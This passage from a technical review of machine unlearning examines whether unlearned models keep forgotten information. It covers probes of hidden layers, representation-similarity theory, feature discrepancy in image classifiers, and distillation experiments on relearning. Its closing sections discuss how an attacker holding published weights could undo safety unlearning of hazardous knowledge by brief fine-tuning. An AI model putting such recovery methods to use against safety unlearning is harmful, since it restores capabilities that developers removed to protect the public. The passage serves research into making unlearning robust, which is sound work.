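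They ran this test on the original model, and a natural next step would be to run it on unlearned models. If an unlearned model's activations lifted the recipient from 61% to, say, 80%, those activations would have to contain forgotten information. A result of 61% would be less conclusive, because the information might still be present in a form that the recipient's later layers can't use.

Their own unlearning method uses the logit lens to find, for each token, the layer from which the answer stays the top prediction. It then trains the model to make that layer's activation orthogonal to the answer's row in the prediction head. On TOFU with ten authors to forget, a Llama-3.1-8B unlearned this way had an average forget quality (higher is better) of 0.89, against 0.54 for the best of five other methods. With 20 authors to forget, the average was 0.72 for the same model but only 0.16 for the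 smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

Some unlearned models gave the same made-up names as the retrained model. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, the retrained model made up "Anaya Jehangir", and the unlearned model gave the same wrong name. For an author born in Tokyo, the retrained model made up "Hiroshi Saito", and so did models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and the new method. Presumably the models started from the same pretrained weights and learned the same retain set, so they produce the same guess once the real name is gone. These examples are hand-picked, and Kim and colleagues compared answers, not activations, but they show that an unlearned model's answers can come close to a retrained model's.

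### Decoding the hidden layers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for forgotten answers by training a new prediction head for each layer. They began with a proof that extends the one by Yong and colleagues. Instead of a direction that the head ignores completely, which Llama-2-7B may not have, they need only a direction $v$ to which it responds weakly. Adding the same constant to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they measure the response by how far the entries of $Wv$ are from being all equal. Call the largest deviation $\varepsilon$. If the forgotten fact $S$ shifts the activation by an amount $\mu_S$ along $v$, and the rest of the activation doesn't depend on $S$, then the next token $Z$ reveals at most

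$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

about the fact, given the text so far, $C$.

Suppose a writer is equally likely to be a novelist or a poet, and the shift is 5 for novelists and −5 for poets, so its variance is 25. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the output reveals at most 0.0025 nats about the genre, compared with the 0.69 nats needed to know it for certain. Someone reading the activations could easily identify the genre, provided the other variation along that direction is small. As before, the proof shows that a model could hide a fact this way, but it doesn't show that unlearned models do.

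The experiments used unlearned models from three benchmarks: TOFU, MUSE-News (BBC news articles) and WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology). Each new head was trained to produce the forgotten answers from one layer's activations, using 80% of the forget-set questions, and tested on the remaining 20%. On TOFU, models unlearned with almost every method leaked more from their hidden layers than from their normal output. On MUSE-News, the new heads recovered a good deal of the articles' wording from models whose own output reproduced almost none of it.

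One question in MUSE-News is when Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John, and the correct answer is 2005. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a head trained on layer 28 of each model gave 2005 in all three cases.

The study reports no retrained model as a control, so its evidence of hidden knowledge is weaker than it looks. For Llama-2-7B, a new head has 131 million weights (4,096 inputs times 32,000 outputs), and training it on most of the forget set gives it plenty of opportunity to learn the facts afresh. If the questions were split without regard to author, about 16 of the 20 questions about each TOFU author would be in the training portion, and an answer about a writer's best-known novel may well reveal the genre asked about in a held-out question. Training the same heads on a retrained model would show how much of the recovery comes from the heads. Any recovery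 beyond that in the unlearned models would be leftover knowledge, as with linear probes on image classifiers.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method that trains the model against such heads, so that they can no longer extract the answers. On TOFU it leaked less than the alternatives by most of their measures. They also count its membership inference score in its favour. This score measures how improbable the least likely tokens of a forget-set text are under the model, in standard deviations from the value expected under the model's own predictions. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and the new method −104.6. A model that had never seen the text would hardly assign such extreme probabilities, and anyone who could measure them could immediately tell which authors the developer had tried to remove.

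## Does a remaining difference matter if the answers already match?

Whether a remaining difference matters depends on what happens to the model afterwards. If people only read its answers, a difference in its activations may be harmless, because many internal arrangements give the same behaviour. The unlearned vision transformers that matched a retrained model's outputs but computed them differently may be just as good at classifying images. On this view, a low CKA with a retrained model is not in itself a reason to worry.

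But developers usually go on to fine-tune a model for new tasks or delete more data from it, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the forgotten material back in. Dolgova and colleagues therefore ask whether two models that give the same answers now will still do so after more training.

### One training step on the head

They start with the simplest kind of further training, which freezes the layers and updates only the prediction head. Suppose an unlearned and a retrained model give identical scores on a set of inputs. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on input $x_i$ changes the head to

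$$W^+=W-\eta\,g_i\,h(x_i)^\top,$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the activation and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Both models have the same $g_i$ because they have the same scores. The step changes the scores for any input $x_j$ by $-\eta\,g_i$ times the dot product of $h(x_i)$ and $h(x_j)$. Training on one example therefore has the most effect on inputs with similar activations, and which inputs those are may differ between the two models.

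Collect each model's dot products in a table $K$, as CKA does, and let $F_i^+$ hold the scores for all inputs after a step on $x_i$. Then

$$\sum_i\frac{\|F^+_{\text{ret},i}-F^+_{\text{unl},i}\|^2}{\eta^2\|g_i\|^2}=\|K_{\text{ret}}-K_{\text{unl}}\|_F^2.$$

The left side is the disagreement after one step, adjusted for the size of the step and summed over the examples. The right side is the squared difference between the two similarity tables.

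Two inputs are enough to see this. Suppose they are questions about two forgotten writers, and the head has one output and uses only the first of two neurons, so $W=(1,0)$. The retrained model can't tell the writers apart and gives both questions the activation $(1,0)$. The unlearned model gives them $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. Both models output 1 for both questions, but their tables differ:

$$K_{\text{ret}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{\text{unl}}=\begin{pmatrix}5&-3\\-3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

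Every entry differs by 4, so the squared difference is $4\times16=64$.

One step that raises the score for the first question, with $g=-1$ and $\eta=0.1$, adds a tenth of that question's activation to each model's head. The retrained model's head becomes $(1.1,0)$ and outputs 1.1 for both questions. The unlearned model's head becomes $(1.1,0.2)$ and outputs 1.5 for the first question and 0.7 for the second. The models now differ by 0.4 on each question. The squared differences add up to 0.32, and dividing by $\eta^2=0.01$ gives 32. A step on the second question instead also gives 32, for a total of 64. After a single training example about one writer, the unlearned model gives different outputs for the two writers, while the retrained model still gives the same output for both.

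The result also shows that the objection is right about some differences. Rotating the activations or swapping neurons leaves every dot product unchanged, so if the head changes to match, no head update will reveal the difference. Other differences affect the table but matter little. If one model's activations are twice as large and its head's weights half as large, the scores are the same, but each step moves them four times as far. A smaller step size would remove this difference in learning speed.

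Centring the activations first, as CKA does, never increases the right side of the equation. So a large difference after centring guarantees some disagreement, but a small one doesn't rule it out. If the unlearned model gave both questions the activation $(1,5)$, centring would remove the shift entirely, yet the same training step would raise its output to 3.6, compared with 1.1 for the retrained model.

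How much this matters in practice depends on $g_i$, which is close to zero for an example the model already gets right with confidence, and large in relearning, where the model starts out wrong about every forgotten example.

Dolgova and colleagues also consider feeding the retrained model's activations into the unlearned model's head. If this swap doesn't change the head's outputs, and still doesn't after updates on any of 513 inputs whose activations span all 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's last layer, then the two sets of activations must be identical. But a well-trained classifier makes little use of many of those dimensions. With ten classes, neural collapse pulls the activations towards ten points, which span at most ten dimensions, so differences in the other dimensions could stay hidden through a lot of training.

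### Deleting data can add a feature

Erasing every trace of the forget set is not always enough for unlearning, because retraining can develop a feature that the original model never had. The shortcut example mentioned earlier proves this. In it, each input has a shortcut $s$ and a pair of numbers built from two random signs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each 1 or −1. The forget set is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data.

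| | Label $y$ | Shortcut | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | $z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(z_1,z_2)$ |
| Forget set | $-z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,(z_1,z_2)$ |

The shortcut always reveals the label, while the pair reveals it only through the product of its two numbers, a pattern known as XOR. The rule linking the product to the label reverses between the retain set and the forget set. With a forget set of 1%, the product is ±0.01 in the retain set and ±0.99 in the forget set. Weighted by the sizes of the sets, the contributions $0.99\times0.01$ and $-0.01\times0.99$ cancel exactly.

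The network is

$$f=a\,s+\tfrac12(u\cdot\tilde z)^2-\tfrac12(v\cdot\tilde z)^2,$$

where $\tilde z$ is the pair. It can represent XOR because a product is a difference of two squares. Training starts with $a=0$ and $u=v=(\delta,0)$, where $\delta$ is a small number. On the full data, the cancellation keeps $u$ and $v$ where they are, and only $a$ grows. Without the forget set, $u$ and $v$ move apart, and the XOR feature eventually becomes so strong that the shortcut's share of the variance goes to zero.

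Training on random labels for the forget set doesn't reproduce this. It pushes the model towards neutral outputs on the forget set, which the network produces by developing just enough XOR to cancel the shortcut on those inputs. The ratio of the shortcut's strength (its variance) to XOR's approaches $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, which is 49.5 for a forget set of 1%, whereas in the retrained model it goes to zero. Adding normal training on the retain set doesn't change the limit for random labels.

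Gradient ascent reaches the retrained model's balance of features, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the ratio of its time to retraining time approaches 1 if the starting weights are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough.

These results describe very long training, and their formulas show how long. With a forget set of 1%, $c=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut after a training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) of about $10^{320}$. With a weaker shortcut, $c=0.1$, and larger starting weights, $\delta=1$, this time is about 540. In the long run, gradient ascent would need about 88% of the retraining time with the strong shortcut but only 0.4% with the weak one. So in these two cases, gradient ascent is slow only where retraining would never change the features in practice. The construction proves that deletion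 can require a new feature, but not that this is common.

### Missing features and surplus features

Since retraining can both add and remove features, a useful comparison has to separate the two. The group comparison described earlier, in which Dolgova and colleagues cluster the main directions of 20 models into features, does this by working in one direction at a time. Let $R$ be the reference group, with features of strength $w_t$, and $M$ the group under test. The directional feature discrepancy is

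$$D(R,M)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2\,d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}},\qquad d_t=\sqrt{1-\min(1,\rho_t/\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the highest correlation between feature $t$ and any of the main directions in $M$, and $\gamma$ is the threshold for a match. A feature adds nothing to $D$ if it has a good match, and adds its full strength if it has no counterpart. $D(R,M)$ therefore measures how much of $R$ is missing from $M$, and $D(M,R)$ measures how much of $M$ is missing from $R$.

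In the four-input example that introduced CKA, model A had variances in the ratio 18 to 2 along two directions, and model B kept only the larger. This gives $D(A,B)=2/\sqrt{18^2+2^2}\approx0.11$ and $D(B,A)=0$. If A is the retrained model, the unlearned model B lacks a feature it should have. If B is the retrained model, the unlearned model A has a surplus feature, possibly leftover knowledge. CKA is 0.994 in both cases.

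The measure still gives strong features more weight, though less steeply than CKA. It also leaves out everything outside the leading directions, which hold about 80% of the variance, so it could miss a few surviving facts. Once a feature has a match, its strength no longer affects the result. Dolgova and colleagues checked strengths separately and found that matched features often differed a good deal in strength from the original's, especially on the forget set.

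### What the mismatch predicts

Their main experiment made ViT-Tiny unlearn one class from each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups of related classes, a fifth of the training data. To test whether missing features matter, they froze each model's layers and trained a new head to recognise 102 kinds of flower.

In the table, "missing features" means $D(R,M)$ on the flower pictures, with the retrained models as $R$. The CIFAR-100 test set includes the 20 removed classes, which a retrained model can't classify correctly.

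| Model | Forgotten classes | CIFAR-100 test | Missing features | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0 | 90.29% |
| Original | – | – | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
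| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 65.4% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Random labels brought accuracy on the forgotten classes to 0.4%, almost the same as retraining, but lowered accuracy on flowers by nearly 15 percentage points. Methods with more features missing tended to be less accurate. NegGrad+ is the only clear exception, with more features missing than SalUn but better accuracy. Results on a second set of pictures, showing 37 cat and dog breeds, followed the same trend.

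The original model does almost as well on flowers as the retrained one, so the losses are evidence of damage, not leftover knowledge. Ordinary test accuracy also gives some warning of this damage. If we leave out influence unlearning, the two methods with the best CIFAR-100 accuracy, representation unlearning and NegGrad+, were also among the best three on flowers. That would explain why NegGrad+ is out of order.

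Dolgova and colleagues also tested relearning. They again froze the layers, but trained the new head on the retain set and half of the forget set, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. The more a model's features differed from the retrained model's in either direction, the further its accuracy was from the retrained model's. The original model and influence unlearning formed a separate cluster. Their features had hardly changed, which made the forgotten classes easy to recover.

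Representation unlearning best illustrates why a check straight after unlearning isn't enough. Of the eight methods, it came closest to retraining in accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets. But it also had the largest feature discrepancy on the forget set and one of the largest gaps after relearning.

This gap can mean that a model recovers the forgotten classes either more easily or less easily than a retrained one. The result therefore concerns how far a model departs from retraining, not how fast it relearns. It doesn't contradict the relearning test of Yong and colleagues, where a higher CKA with retraining didn't mean slower relearning.

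The pattern also appeared in a ResNet-56 with a smaller forget set, 4.64% of the training data, made up of pictures of sea animals with blue borders and plants with green borders. When a ViT-Tiny trained on photographs of house numbers had to unlearn one digit, most of the unlearned models stayed close to the original.

### Putting the features back

Models with more missing features could do worse for some other reason, such as general damage. So Dolgova and colleagues changed the features directly. They paired each unlearned model with the retrained model from the same random seed and made two kinds of change:

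- Injection adds a missing feature by giving the head an extra input, the retrained model's own response for that feature.
- Ablation removes a surplus feature by subtracting it from the unlearned model's activations.

They corrected the mismatch in four stages, about a quarter at a time, and trained a new head at each stage. For SalUn, injection closed most of the gap on flowers and on cats and dogs, while adding the same number of random features did not. In the relearning test, they removed surplus features and added missing ones together, which also brought SalUn much closer to retraining. As a control, they removed the same features but added random ones instead of the missing ones. This helped less, but it still helped, so some of the improvement came from the removals alone. For AMUN, whose relearning gap had the opposite sign, using the missing features made the gap smaller, while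 using random ones made it larger. Experiments with LTD and NegGrad+ gave similar results, as did relearning tests on forget-set pictures that had not been used to choose the features.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but the control for injection is weak. The random features are projections of the unlearned model's own activations, so they give a linear head nothing it couldn't already compute. The injected features come from another network that does the task better, and adding them should improve the head whether or not that network is the retrained one. A fairer control would inject features from the original model, or from an unrelated network that is equally good at flowers. If those helped just as much, the missing features would matter because they are useful for the task, not because retraining would have produced them.

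### The same outputs from different starting weights

All of that evidence comes from image classifiers with frozen layers. A language-model experiment goes further, because it trains the whole network and makes the outputs match almost perfectly beforehand. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if an unlearning method achieved everything that output tests can ask for. (This is a different group from the Lee, Kim and Jo who devised the activation-patching test.)

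They built small models so that they could control everything the models had seen. The original had 100 million parameters and trained on about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. A never-exposed model of the same design trained only on the English. The aim was to remove Korean. The experiment then went like this:

1. Train a copy of the original to reproduce the never-exposed model's probabilities for the next token, on both English and Korean text. This kind of imitation is called distillation.
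2. Do the same with a model that starts from random weights.
3. Check that the outputs match. For both students, the divergence from the never-exposed model's probabilities fell to nearly zero.
4. Train both students and the never-exposed model on Korean for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates, and track how well each predicts new Korean text.

The student that started from the original relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it slowly, at about the same rate as the never-exposed model. The order was the same at every learning rate. The relearning used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original's training data.

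A second version of the experiment used arithmetic tasks and models with 300 million parameters. The goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The student that started from the original model again recovered the removed skills much faster than the other two models.

The student with random starting weights makes this convincing. It had also processed Korean text, with the never-exposed model's poor guesses as its targets, and had trained on more text than the never-exposed model, but neither gave it a head start. The fast student differed in its starting weights, so those weights must have kept something that its outputs no longer showed. The experiment doesn't show where, since Lee and colleagues compared relearning rather than activations. Computing CKA between each student and the never-exposed model would be a useful test of whether CKA could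 have distinguished the one that relearned quickly. The experiments also removed an entire language or two arithmetic operations, and much more of the network probably depends on those than on 20 invented authors.

The same result suggests a remedy, which is to train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs. Lee and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods (GradDiff, RMU, and one that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the forget set) and then trained a randomly initialised student on each unlearned model's outputs. The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, in some cases about as slowly as the model that never saw the forgotten data. The weakest case was RMU on arithmetic, where unlearning had left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and had cut accuracy from 87.5% to 62% on the operations the model was meant to retain.

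Starting from scratch gives up most of the savings that make unlearning attractive. A compromise is to damage the unlearned model's weights and then repair the model by distillation:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unl}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest settings, the result resisted relearning as well as the never-exposed model did, for 60–80% of the compute. On a larger existing model, Gemma-2-2B, the method also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but it cost about five percentage points on a test of general knowledge.

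In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a personal account of the work, its first author is more pessimistic and concludes that unlearning that takes little compute and survives a determined attacker may be impossible, because a network doesn't store an ability in a separate place where it could be removed. Two small experiments can't establish that. The author also concedes that hiding the behaviour may be enough, depending on the threat and how severe the risk is.

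### Who needs a model that resembles a retrained one?

People want different things from unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for methods that aim to match retraining, but they take several objections seriously. One is that in many products the only risk is exposure, so a model that reliably doesn't give out the information is good enough. They accept that this is often true, but say it falls short when the goal is to remove the data's influence or when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model.

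Another objection is that a retrained model may not be what anyone wants. It may give a made-up answer where the original model gave the right one, and it may still give the "forgotten" answer because the same fact appears in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues reply that both are correct behaviour if the goal is to remove the influence of particular data. Someone who wants the model to give no answer in either case has a different goal and should use a different standard. That seems right, but it also means that a mismatch with a retrained model isn't a failure for many purposes.

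Even by their strict definition, comparing an unlearned model's behaviour with a retrained model's can be enough, as long as the tests go beyond the questions in the forget set. Suppose a company trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must now remove that data's influence. A model that refuses the original problems but keeps the improved reasoning still benefits from the data. Comparing its answers to new mathematics problems with a retrained model's would reveal this without examining activations. They also recommend trying to recover the forgotten material by fine-tuning, again with a retrained model for comparison.

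Yu and colleagues think the field should reconsider what unlearning is supposed to achieve, but for a different reason. The result of unlearning depends on the order in which a model was trained, and outsiders often can't find out that order.

For privacy, a remaining difference matters if someone can use it to learn about the person who withdrew. If a UK Biobank participant withdraws, a leftover feature that identifies their record is a privacy risk, at least if outsiders can read the model's activations or train it further. The participant has no reason to care if the classifier has unusual features for other people's scans. They would be satisfied with a model that matches a retrained one, or with a model that differs from it only in ways unrelated to them.

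In copyright disputes, whether a remaining internal difference matters depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that a model recites passages from a book, it is resolved once the model can't be made to recite them, even if the internal difference remains. But a comparison with retraining is hard to avoid if the complaint is that the developer benefited from the book at all, because only a model trained without the book shows what that benefit was.

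Unlearning for safety has the least to do with matching a retrained model. A developer who wants a model that can't help make a pathogen would be glad if it knew less than a retrained model, provided it stayed useful for other things. If the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, blocking the answers may be enough, as long as clever prompts can't get around the block. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can repeat the relearning experiment, and a hidden difference like the one Lee and colleagues found could let them undo the unlearning in a few hundred steps. Even then, the developer needs the model to relearn slowly, not to have similar activations. The student that started from random weights relearned slowly, although nobody had trained its activations to resemble the never-exposed model's.
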